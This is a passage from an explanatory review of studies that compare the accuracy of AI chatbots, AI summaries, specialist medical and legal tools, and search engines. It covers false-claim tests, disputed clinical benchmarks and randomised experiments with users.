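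The 35% and the 7% are not directly comparable, because the stories were different and the 7% leaves out muddled replies. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) provides a closer match for 2026. It tested chatbots on false claims favourable to China. Ten Western chatbots failed to correct the claims 24% of the time, and seven Chinese ones failed 53% of the time. The Chinese chatbots failed mainly by declining to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive, which leaves people uninformed but does not tell them anything false.

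Chatbots handle new rumours less well than old ones. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had covered and 76% of those that no such fact-checker had covered. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* says that its audits test claims in the month they are spreading, and that repeating a test some weeks later will probably give different results because models begin to cite new corrections.

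### Questions whose answer is "no"

The propaganda tests used only false stories, so they can't show whether a tool can tell true from false or simply rejects many claims. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs, more than half of them about health. The correct answer was "yes" for 8,385 and "no" for 3,780. The researchers tested three search engines (Baidu, Bing China and Sogou), the AI summaries on each, and three language models answering from memory.

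A page of links doesn't give a single yes-or-no answer, so the researchers simulated two kinds of user. The "lazy" user reads down the results and accepts the first clear answer. The "diligent" user collects three clear answers and accepts the majority answer.

| Type of tool | Right, when it gave a clear answer | Gave no clear answer | Right, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines, lazy user | 74.1–75.2% | 4.5–16.8% | 61.6–71.8% |
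| AI summaries | 73.8–74.3% | 17.5–24.1% | 56.3–61.3% |
| Models from memory | 73.2–78.9% | 24.4–57.3% | 33.7–55.3% |

Search engines score best in the last column, where "uncertain" counts as no better than a wrong answer. Qwen-Max, the most cautious model, gave a clear but wrong answer to about 9% of questions, while the lazy user of Baidu ended up with one about 24% of the time. Qwen-Max is safer for someone who will look elsewhere after an "uncertain", but much less useful to someone who needs an answer now.

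None of these scores is impressive, because a tool that answered "yes" to every question would have been right 69% of the time. The tools all leaned towards "yes". With the search engines, the lazy user was right on more than 88% of questions whose answer was "yes" but only 32–45% of those whose answer was "no". AI summaries were right on more than 82% of the "yes" questions and less than 60% of the "no" questions, and the models on more than 77% and less than 65%.

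Being diligent hardly helped with the "no" questions. Liu, Feng and colleagues suggest that web pages are more likely to support a claim than contradict it. If so, someone who reads three results may find only pages that agree with the question. Searching for evidence against the claim may work better, though the study didn't test that.

The exact numbers warrant caution. The three models had no access to search and were not the newest even when the researchers ran the test in early 2026. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, also produced the answer key by reading a passage for each question, and it helped mark the results. Human checks of small samples mostly agreed with it.

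### Where a news passage came from

An ordinary search engine has an advantage in finding the article a quotation came from, because it can match the exact words. For *AI Search Has A Citation Problem* (March 2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools on this task. They gave each tool passages from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link. Over 60% of the replies were wrong, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt only 15 times.

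The researchers had picked passages for which Google returned the original among its first three results. That proves the task was possible, but the test doesn't measure how often Google would succeed on passages chosen at random. The products have changed a great deal since, so the error rates are out of date.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC and published in October 2025, found significant problems in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded around 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 45% includes any significant problem, such as a missing source or too little context, though it is often quoted as an error rate. Voronoi, for example, cites it as the share of cases in which assistants misrepresented the news. Major accuracy problems affected 20%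 of answers and serious sourcing problems affected 31%. An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, had found significant problems in 51% of answers.

Assistants could still misattribute a story in 2026. In NPR's test, Meta AI credited the French magazine *Le Point* with a report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. The magazine had never published such a report, and the claim came from a fake video in its name. Meta AI's caveat that it could find no official confirmation came only in the sixth paragraph. Searching for the words and opening the original is a safer way to check a quotation or an attribution.

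### How much variety the answers contain

A set of correct answers can still be too narrow to help someone understand a topic. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how many different claims a tool makes about a topic. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics, which produced 1.7 million replies. Another model broke the replies into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing. For comparison, the researchers took the top 40 Google results for each topic.

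The score comes from ecology, where it describes the variety of species in a habitat. If *p*ᵢ is the share of claims in group *i*, then

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Four groups of equal size give a score of 4. If one group makes up 85% of the claims and the other three 5% each, the score drops to about 1.8, because most replies make the same point. A score twice as high means twice the effective number of different claims.

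All the models scored lower for variety than the Google results. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Give You a Smaller Slice of Knowledge Than Google* (2026) reports scores of 2,621 for the most varied system and 3,110 for web search. The article calls this 18.7% less variety, but the system scored about 16% lower than search, and 18.7% is how much higher search scored. Wright and colleagues think the way they sampled web pages understates the gap.

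The gap has been closing, since newer models generally gave more varied answers than those of three years earlier. Fetching web pages before answering also made answers more varied, more so for topics about the United States than for some other countries. Surprisingly, small models gave more varied answers than large ones. On topics tied to a particular country, what the models had memorised matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language.

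It's unclear how much this matters to someone with one question, since few people read 40 web pages and nobody reads 200 replies. The score also counts false claims as variety, so part of the web's lead may be errors. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, avoided counting errors by considering only valid answers. They found that leading models often reduced a large range of valid answers to a few standard ones. This does no harm when a question has one right answer, but someone comparing options or learning about a disputed subject may never hear of the other valid answers.

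### Marking errors and missing users

Most of these tests need questions with one correct answer, because a program has to mark thousands of replies. They therefore cover facts and false claims well but hardly cover advice on a person's own case.

Automatic marking also becomes less trustworthy as the tools improve. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 3% of correct answers and wrongly passes 10% of incorrect ones. A tool that is wrong 9% of the time will appear to be wrong 10.8% of the time. A tool that is wrong only 1% of the time will appear to be wrong 3.9% of the time, and most of its recorded errors will be correct answers that the grader failed. Marking can also be less accurate for one tool than another. In the Chinese comparison, the automatic labels agreed with human ones on 86% of AI summaries but only 80% of search results.

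Google may also give a right answer to a question and then a wrong one seconds later, as the Miami Herald notes. A score from thousands of questions averages out this variation, but users can't tell from it whether the answer they are reading is right.

Nobody in these tests reads the answer, notices that something looks odd and asks again. The simulated users in the Chinese study come closest, but they accept a pharmacy's advert as readily as a health service's page. Real people can do better, sometimes with little effort. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually produces a better second answer. Tests that mark only the first reply don't measure this improvement.

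## Tests of the tools without users in medicine and law

Tests have found that specialist retrieval tools for doctors and lawyers have a less clear advantage over general assistants than you would expect, given that the specialist tools search only vetted sources. In medicine, two comparisons that appeared in June 2026 reached opposite conclusions about the same product.

### Search engines and models on health questions

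Earlier tests compared general tools. *Evaluating Search Engines and Large Language Models for Answering Health Questions* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) tested four search engines and seven language models on 150 health questions. The search engines answered 50–70% of the questions correctly and the models about 80%. Many of the search results didn't answer the question, which lowered the engines' scores. The models' accuracy depended on the wording of the prompt, and the smaller models improved by up to 30% when they also received search results. All the models are now out of date, so the study is mainly useful as a baseline.

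*Comparing large language models and search engine responses to common orthodontic questions* (Ren and Sun, 2026) found a similar order in a December 2024 test. Experts gave the responses from five language models a median quality score of 4.00, and those from three search engines 3.50.

Medical librarians are a tougher comparison because they search the literature for a living. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* (Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues, 2026) tested five free chatbots against evidence summaries that librarians at Vanderbilt University wrote on 45 clinical questions. The librarians usually need about eight hours per question. Of the chatbots' 225 answers, collected in early 2025, 47 matched the librarians' key points fully, 177 matched partly and one did not match at all. When the only difference was added information, the librarians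 had usually added more. No clinician checked either set of answers, so these figures measure how closely the chatbots agreed with the librarians, not how accurate either was.

### General models against specialist medical tools

OpenEvidence is free to verified US clinicians and carries adverts. The company estimates that 40% of US physicians use it. UpToDate Expert AI adds a language model to a reference work that many hospitals subscribe to. A team led from NYU Langone Health in New York compared both with general models. The first version of the study, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, used only public test questions. The version in *Nature Medicine*, from June 2026, used newer models and had three parts:

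- 500 questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam.
- 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, each with a list of things that doctors think a good answer should include or avoid.
- 100 questions that clinicians had put to the hospital's own version of GPT during their work. Twelve doctors rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them.

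Dennstädt, in *Medicine*, an article on the German technology site heise, gives these scores:

| System | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real questions (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |

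The general models came first in all three parts, but not always by much. Claude led OpenEvidence on MedQA by three questions out of 500. The specialist tools did only about as well as Google's AI Overview (last column), which is free. The researchers included it because clinicians routinely come across it, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*.

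UpToDate's average may be low partly because it refused to answer 19% of the real questions, while the general models refused 1–3%. If the doctors gave every refusal the lowest mark, the answers UpToDate did give would average about 3.7, roughly level with Gemini's.

OpenEvidence's lowest mark was for clarity, at 2.84, and the researchers concluded that its weakness was "communication, not knowledge". That conclusion looks too generous given their own table of the doctors' comments, in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026). Of 33 comments that an answer left out something important for safety, 12 were about OpenEvidence and no more than four were about any one general model. However, the comments were optional, and the team sorted them into categories only afterwards. The doctors also flagged harmful or invented content separately, and those flags showed no significant difference between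 systems, though 100 questions are too few to rule out a modest one.

### The dispute over the NYU study

Both companies criticized the study, and OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract it (Spichak, 2026, *Generalist Versus Specialist*). One complaint was that MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have seen the questions and answers in training. The journal's reviewers had already raised this concern, and the team had responded by adding the 100 real questions, which had never been public. The general models still did better on those questions.

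MedQA is no longer much use for comparing leading systems. TechTarget reports that a newer OpenEvidence model answered all 660 questions in the company's own test correctly. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, getting two wrong.

Another problem with the HealthBench scores is that OpenAI wrote the test and an OpenAI model won it. The three competing general models also served as the panel that marked the answers. One reviewer complained, "We are being played by the tech companies." The team agreed that the doctors' ratings should be the main evidence.

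Those ratings have weaknesses. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT who was not involved, told Spichak that general models have an advantage with human raters because they write more fluently. Clarity was one of the four things the doctors rated, so good writing was meant to earn some credit, but it may also have raised the marks for correctness. The doctors also often disagreed about individual answers. Their agreement was only 0.10–0.20 on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The overall order is more trustworthy than the mark for any one answer, because most disagreements were by a single point and all 12 doctors ranked the general models above the specialist tools on average.

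OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. It said the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a rival product at their hospital, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Eric Oermann, who led the research, replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the journal required. Neither statement shows whether the request influenced the work. UpToDate's objection is easier to assess. The team published its marking guide and some sample questions but not the full set, so nobody else can repeat the most important part of the study.

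### A test that OpenEvidence won

Later that June, another academic group, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), reported the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They took 620 questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence and compared its answers with those of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search switched on. For each question, a doctor in the relevant specialty saw two unlabelled answers side by side and, on each of five measures, chose the better one or called it a tie. In all, 149 doctors took part.

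The study's main score is the win difference:

(wins − losses) / comparisons

A system that wins 50 of 100 comparisons, loses 30 and ties 20 has a win difference of 20 points. For accuracy, the win differences were +24.7 for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, completeness, ease of checking and quality of sources.

OpenEvidence helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the doctors. None of the researchers worked for the company, and they analysed the results without knowing which system was which. The company emailed 12,000 doctors, but only 1.2% completed the survey, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. The account holders probably inflated its lead somewhat, since they gave it +33.8 for accuracy and the other doctors gave it +22.6. Doctors without accounts still clearly preferred it.

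It is less clear that the doctors were judging accuracy. Half of the comparisons took 127 seconds or less, which is little time to read two answers and rate them on five measures, let alone look anything up. They saw no citations in the main analysis, yet they gave OpenEvidence its biggest lead, +38.8, for the quality of its sources. Every system also did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence still came out ahead when its answers were shorter.

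The most obvious explanation for the two results is where the questions came from. NYU used questions that clinicians had chosen to ask a GPT model, and Feng and colleagues used questions that doctors had chosen to ask OpenEvidence. In each test, the kind of tool that had originally received the questions performed better. If doctors know roughly what each tool is good at, both results could be right.

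That can't be the whole explanation, because Feng and colleagues also tried 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence won those by +14.1 for accuracy. In the NYU study, it had trailed by at least 14 points on HealthBench. Feng and colleagues tested newer models and had doctors compare pairs of answers, whereas the NYU study had language models mark each answer against a list. When Feng and colleagues had language models repeat the doctors' comparisons, the models generally agreed with the doctors on the winner but ranked the rest differently, and GPT-5.5 noticeably favored its own answers.

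### Hard cases and simple lookups

A third study's results favor the specialist tools. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) based 100 cases on messages in which Stanford doctors asked a specialist for advice about a patient. A panel of 29 doctors rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases, such as ordering a particular test, by how much good or harm they would do. The researchers then checked which of these actions each system recommended.

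In the 2026 version of the study, a doctor who followed a system's advice exactly would have risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test. Four specialist tools had the lowest rates, and as a group they did better than the best general models. Telling the systems to be thorough improved the general models and made the specialist tools worse, but didn't change the ranking.

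This study also casts doubt on one part of the NYU method. The NYU team typed its questions into the specialist tools' websites but used developer interfaces for the general models, because the specialist tools offered none at the time. When Wu and colleagues tested products both ways, the versions they tested by hand did worse every time. They ran the two rounds on different dates, so the method may not be the only cause, but testing by hand could have put the specialist tools at a disadvantage in the NYU comparison.

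Adam Rodman, a physician who helped to lead the NOHARM study, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups, such as a drug dose, and a general model for tricky cases that need a second opinion. Using OpenEvidence for lookups makes sense, since a dose is a specific fact that a vetted page should contain. Using a general model for second opinions fits the evidence less well, because NOHARM consists of such cases and the specialist tools did better on them. This is one experienced user's habit, but it may still be a good one, since a doctor can challenge a general model's answers over several messages and NOHARM scored a single reply.

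None of this shows which tool is better for patients' health. Rodman said the real questions were the most compelling part of the NYU study, but he also said that nobody expects a reference work to necessarily change patients' outcomes.

### Google's AI Overviews on health

Patients are far more likely to see a Google AI Overview than an answer from OpenEvidence. For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues typed 3,611 HealthBench questions into Google in September 2026, and an Overview appeared for 96.4% of them.

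The researchers used a language model to check whether the cited pages supported each statement. It found support for 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements that it could check. Two people then checked 100 statements by hand and found that the model was too strict. It had recognised 76.1% of the supported statements (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of the unsupported ones (its specificity). A standard formula corrects for such mistakes:

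corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or about 56.7%. The correction rests on only 100 statements, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 69%. Even the top of that range is well below the 89% that Xu and colleagues found for trending searches, though their questions were simpler and their check was more lenient. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

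The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points when a language model marked them against the doctors' lists. They scored 54.2% for accuracy and only 21.6% for completeness, and even the lost accuracy points came mostly from missing content, so the overall score doesn't mean that 62% of what they told people was false. The lists were also written for chatbots, whose replies tend to be longer. The Overviews did well at spotting emergencies, directing people to care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of the relevant cases.

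More worryingly, for 22.2% of the 2,065 questions where doctors had named a specific false or dangerous claim to avoid, the Overview made such a claim. Doctors had warned, for example, against advising a blood test every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days.

The study found that Overviews whose citations supported more of their statements were no more accurate or complete than the others (the correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship). This is its most useful result, because people often judge an answer by its citations. Overviews without any citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness together, and those with citations scored 39.2%. Among short questions, better-supported answers scored slightly higher, but the correlation was only 0.06.

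So a reader who opens the links and finds that they support the text learns very little about whether a doctor would approve of the answer. One reason is that citations don't show what an answer leaves out. An Overview about ibuprofen and lisinopril could cite a good page for every sentence and still omit the warning about water tablets. Agnoli and colleagues also suggest that Google's model may write the answer largely from what it learned in training and find matching pages afterwards, in which case the links would not show where the advice came from.

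Checking a link is still worthwhile for a particular claim, such as a dose, because the study compared whole answers, not single statements. But it is also necessary to read a whole reliable page on the subject to see what the Overview left out. The ordinary search results are a reasonable place to find one, because the top five scored slightly better than the Overviews' sources on four of six measures of credibility and included more pages from hospitals and public health services.

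### Legal research tools

Specialist legal tools have also delivered less than their makers promised. In 2024, when some companies were advertising legal research without hallucinations, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested the claim in *Hallucination-Free?*. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that didn't support it.

| Tool, 2024 | Accurate | Hallucinated |
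|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 17% |
| GPT-4, without search | 49% | 43% |

The remaining answers were incomplete or refusals. Retrieval helped, since all three legal products hallucinated less than GPT-4, but Westlaw's tool still hallucinated in about one answer in three. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's low rate mainly because it failed to give a full answer to most questions.

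The 202 questions consisted of 80 general research questions, 70 about a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 30 requests for simple facts about a case, and 22 that contained a false assumption. One of these 22 asked why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in *Obergefell*, the US Supreme Court case that established a right to same-sex marriage. Ginsburg had joined the majority, but Ask Practical Law AI gave a made-up reason for the dissent. Legal questions are hard for retrieval even without a false assumption, because the answer may have to combine several judgments, and a case that matches the question perfectly may come from the wrong state or no longer be good law.

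The gap between legal and general tools had narrowed by October 2025, when the testing company Vals AI published its report on legal research. It compared three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT with web search and with lawyers working without AI. The four AI tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT and the legal products were level on accuracy, at about 80%. The legal products were better at citing suitable authorities, averaging 76% to ChatGPT's 70%. Both the tools and the lawyers did worse on questions that spanned several jurisdictions.

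LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, did not take part, so the report can't show how much the products in the Stanford test have improved. Among the tools it covered, a lawyer who only wanted to understand the law would have done almost as well with ChatGPT as with a legal product. A lawyer who had to cite cases to a court had more reason to use a legal product, but would still have needed to open and read every case.

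## Experiments in which people use a chatbot or a search engine to find answers

Someone who uses one of these tools has to phrase the question, read the response and decide what to do with it, so their final answer can be more or less accurate than the tool's. To measure this effect, researchers have randomly assigned people to use a chatbot or a search engine and scored their final answers. Because the assignment is random, a large gap between the groups probably comes from the tool rather than the kind of people who prefer it.

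In most of these experiments, people finished sooner with a chatbot than with a search engine and were about as accurate overall. But the results varied a lot by task, and most of the chatbots date from 2023 or 2024.

### Three tasks in 2023

The experiment by Xu, Feng and Chen is now mostly of historical interest because their GPT-3.5 chatbot couldn't look anything up, but it is still useful because the same people did three different kinds of task. The participants, all in the United States, had to rely on their assigned tool rather than what they already knew. The researchers marked each task out of 10.

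| Task | Chatbot | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Name the first woman in space and her age at the time | 10.00 | 8.19 |
| List five websites for booking a particular flight | 9.81 | 9.74 |
| Fact-check three statements from a news article | 5.83 | 8.37 |
| Average | 8.55 | 8.77 |

Participants timed themselves, and the chatbot group took 11.35 minutes for all three tasks, about 40% less than the Google group's 18.75. Chance could easily explain the 0.22-point gap between their average scores, so the chatbot group showed no clear loss of overall accuracy.

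The average combines a clear win and a clear loss. On the space question, Google's top result contained the answer, but some participants copied the wrong name from the page. It mentioned several people, while the chatbot gave only one name.

The tie on the flight task depends on how the researchers marked it. They gave participants the points for any working flight-booking site, and most chatbot users submitted homepages. The Google users' links tended to go straight to flights between Phoenix and Cincinnati, the two cities in the question. When the researchers counted only those direct links, the chatbot group scored 5.00 and the Google group 8.88. With that stricter marking, the overall averages would have been about 6.9 for the chatbot group and 8.5 for the Google group, and the result probably would not have been called a draw.

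One false statement in the fact-checking task gave the dates of the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference as 7 to 15 December, but the conference ended on the 18th. If someone pasted in the statement and asked whether it was true, the chatbot tended to agree, but when the researchers asked it when the conference took place, it gave the right dates. In the chatbot group, 70.8% of people marked the statement as true. Newer chatbots challenge false claims much more often, as the NPR test showed, so the score of 5.83 is probably too low for today's products. Asking an open question instead of "is this true?" still takes no extra effort.

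People with more education generally did better with Google, while education made no difference to scores with the chatbot. Everyone who used the chatbot got full marks on the space question, which helped people with less education. On the fact-check, chatbot users at all levels of education did about equally badly. The finding about education is tentative because there were only 95 participants, with few at each level.

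The revised version of the paper, from December 2023, adds an experiment in which some people had both tools. Xu, Feng and Chen found that this group's results fell between those of people who had only the chatbot and people who had only the search engine. People with both tools often picked the one that suited the task, but if they had always done so, they should have matched the better of the other two groups on every task. Access to both tools therefore helps less than one might expect unless people know when to switch.

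### Comparing products and choosing between options

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, tested whether a tool that both finds facts and does arithmetic saves people a lot of work when they compare two cars. In spring 2023, 90 people in the United States each decided, for five pairs of SUVs, which car had more cargo space for its length. One group used a search engine that ran on Microsoft's Bing and returned links. The other used a tool that ran on GPT-3.5, answered without looking anything up and handled each query separately from earlier ones.

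For the first four pairs, the GPT group chose correctly 95.3% of the time and the search group 92.3%, a gap that chance could explain. The GPT group took about 1.6 minutes per decision and the search group 3.4.

The researchers included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner in the last pair because GPT-3.5 tended to get its cargo space wrong. The tool often gave the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made the roomier car look smaller. Only 47% of the GPT group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the search group.

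Of the 51 people in the GPT group, 27 received a wrong reply, and all 27 chose the wrong car. None of them noticed the error or tried asking again. The other 24 received a correct reply and chose the right car. Whether someone got a wrong reply depended on what they typed, because the researchers had set the tool to give the same reply to the same words. Most of those misled by a single query had pasted in the whole question. The 11 people who sent four or more queries all got correct information.

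The researchers looked for a question that the model got wrong, so the 47% shows what people do after an error, not how often chatbot users buy the wrong car. The GPT group didn't seem to notice the error, since both groups rated their results as about equally reliable. The GPT group also enjoyed the experience more, rating it 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for the search group.

Spatharioti and colleagues then tested a warning with another 120 people. They used the older GPT-3 because it showed the probability the model had assigned to each number it produced. The tool marked a number in red if that probability was 50% or less. For some participants, it also marked the more probable numbers in green. On a question that the model was likely to get wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red alone and 58% with both.

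The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. Among people whose first query on this question was a complicated comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw colours sent a useful follow-up query, compared with at most 2 of the 19 who saw no colours. The warnings didn't significantly change how people rated the tool.

The warnings might be less useful in practice than they were in this experiment. The researchers supplied the model with the correct measurements for everything except the first query about the difficult pair. The red marks therefore tended to appear where the errors were, and people who asked again got the right figures. In ordinary use, a model can give a wrong number with high confidence, or repeat it when asked again. Even in these favourable conditions, more than 40% of people who were shown warnings chose the wrong car.

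In a much larger study, *A New Era of Online Search?*, Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) tracked how a representative US sample of 1,526 people used either ChatGPT or Google for practical search tasks. The ChatGPT users consulted far fewer original web pages. They were faster and more likely to find the correct solution, but they still preferred Google.

Other researchers sometimes cite this study as evidence that the tools are equally accurate. For example, *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites it for the claim that chatbots don't significantly outperform web search, which understates the result Kaiser and colleagues reported.

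In a 2025 experiment by Liang and others, summarised by Yazan and colleagues, participants used both Bing Chat and Bing Search across 24 tasks. They were equally accurate with each, but needed less time and fewer clicks with Bing Chat. They were also more satisfied with Bing Chat on all 24 tasks and felt that they had done better with it, even though they hadn't. This is a good reason not to judge a tool's accuracy by how successful its users feel.

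Chatbots aren't always faster, though. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, an experiment from October 2026, people chose a live event using a chatbot, ordinary filters or both. Those with only the chatbot took 3.57 minutes on average, compared with 2.75 for filters alone and 2.91 for both. Since there was no right choice, the experiment measured how much people would pay for their chosen event and how satisfied they were with it. People with only the chatbot scored lower on both measures. Some kept asking the chatbot for a long time without finding anything they liked.

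The chatbot's task probably explains this result. In the SUV experiment, the chatbot saved people from opening pages and copying out measurements. When a website already lets people filter its events, a chatbot saves them much less reading, and typing out preferences may take longer than ticking a few boxes.

### Working out what symptoms mean

Chatbots did worse when people used them to interpret symptoms. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the three models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when tested on their own, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time.

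The trial ran from August to October 2024. Each participant worked through up to two of ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a severe headache during a night at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. People in a control group could use any method they would normally use at home, and most relied on an internet search or their own knowledge.

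The control group did significantly better than the chatbot users at naming relevant conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) If about a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the controls would have. The controls were also better at naming the most serious conditions. The paper's summary understates these differences by describing the chatbot users as "no better than the control group".

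The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. Across the trial, people chose the right course of action 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The models on their own were right only 56.3% of the time, so even perfect communication would have left many people with the wrong advice. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

In the transcripts, the chatbots mentioned at least one relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, depending on the model. The models' score was roughly 60 percentage points higher than their users' score. About 26 of those points were therefore lost because the chatbot didn't mention a relevant condition, and the other 34 or so were lost between the chatbot's replies and the participant's final answer.

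Much of the earlier loss came from details that participants left out. The researchers read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. A chatbot told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

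The later loss is more surprising, because by then the right condition was on the screen, usually alongside others. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, of which 38.7% were relevant. Picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random would have done almost as well, so participants could barely tell relevant suggestions from irrelevant ones.

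Web search did not obviously help. People who used Command R+, which searched the web before replying, named slightly fewer relevant conditions on average than people who used the other two models. But Command R+ was also the weakest of the three at naming conditions on its own, so the trial can't separate the effect of searching from the quality of the model.

The scenarios were also imaginary. Someone with a real headache knows how it feels and can answer follow-up questions about it, but may also be frightened or in a hurry. The researchers tried replacing the participants with a language model playing the patient, which would make such tests much cheaper. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

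Huazhong University of Science and Technology ran a larger trial with somewhat newer models, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025. Each read one of 48 short descriptions of an illness and made a first guess without help, then used either DeepSeek (V3 or R1) or a search engine and answered again. Recording the first guess improves on the British trial because it separates what the tool contributed from what people already knew. The registry entry, last updated in November 2025, gives the design but no results.

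One rule in that design could favour DeepSeek. The researchers planned to exclude people in the search group who finished in under three minutes and people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. If hasty people make more mistakes, the higher minimum would remove more of those mistakes from the DeepSeek group. It may be there to allow for DeepSeek's slower replies, but it would help to see the results with and without these exclusions.

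In *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025), people with access to both web search and a chatbot answered 61.4% of health questions correctly. An earlier study reported 65% for the same questions with a search engine alone. The studies had different participants, which could easily explain the small gap. Still, the result gives no sign that adding a chatbot to search made people more accurate. Participants with both tools often moved from search to the chatbot to get better or more relevant information, but they were less likely to verify or reword things once there.

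### Finding health services

People also need to know where to get care and who will pay for it. In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models*, Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025) gave 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, either Google or the free version of Microsoft Copilot, an assistant with search. They completed eight tasks between November 2024 and January 2025. Across all eight, the Copilot group averaged 68.2% and the Google group 65.9%.

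The results for five of the tasks show more variation than the averages suggest:

| Task | Copilot | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Name the service that handles aged-care applications | 84% | 58% |
| List the conditions for a mobility allowance (out of 6) | 4.67 | 3.43 |
| Identify a travel subsidy for a patient | 86% | 80% |
| Find a nearby mental health centre, with its address | 53% | 69% |
| Find a helpline number for someone who speaks little English | 64% | 79% |

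Only the differences in the top two rows were clear enough to rule out chance. The chatbots seemed good at combining rules and general information, while search engines seemed better at leading people to an exact page, address or phone number. This pattern is plausible and resembles the result of the flight task in the 2023 experiment, but a larger trial would need to confirm it.

The marking may have helped the Copilot group. Simmich and colleagues gave points for correct information but took none away for wrong information, and the Copilot group's answers were longer, with a median of 158 characters compared with 65. Someone who copied a long list of conditions could get points for the right ones without being penalised for the wrong ones. In real life, a wrong condition might stop someone from applying for money they are entitled to.

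However, using the free version of Copilot probably held the chatbot group back. When the researchers tested several AI tools without participants in September 2024, all the paid tools were substantially more accurate than the free ones. They chose free Copilot partly because participants could use it without creating an account.

The Australian participants were less enthusiastic about the chatbot than people in most of the other experiments. They were more willing to adopt Google than the chatbot and thought Google took less effort to learn. The idea for the study had come from rural residents who struggled to find services, but about three quarters of the participants lived in cities and most were confident with computers. People who find searching difficult might benefit more from a chatbot or have more trouble spotting its mistakes.

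### Learning political facts

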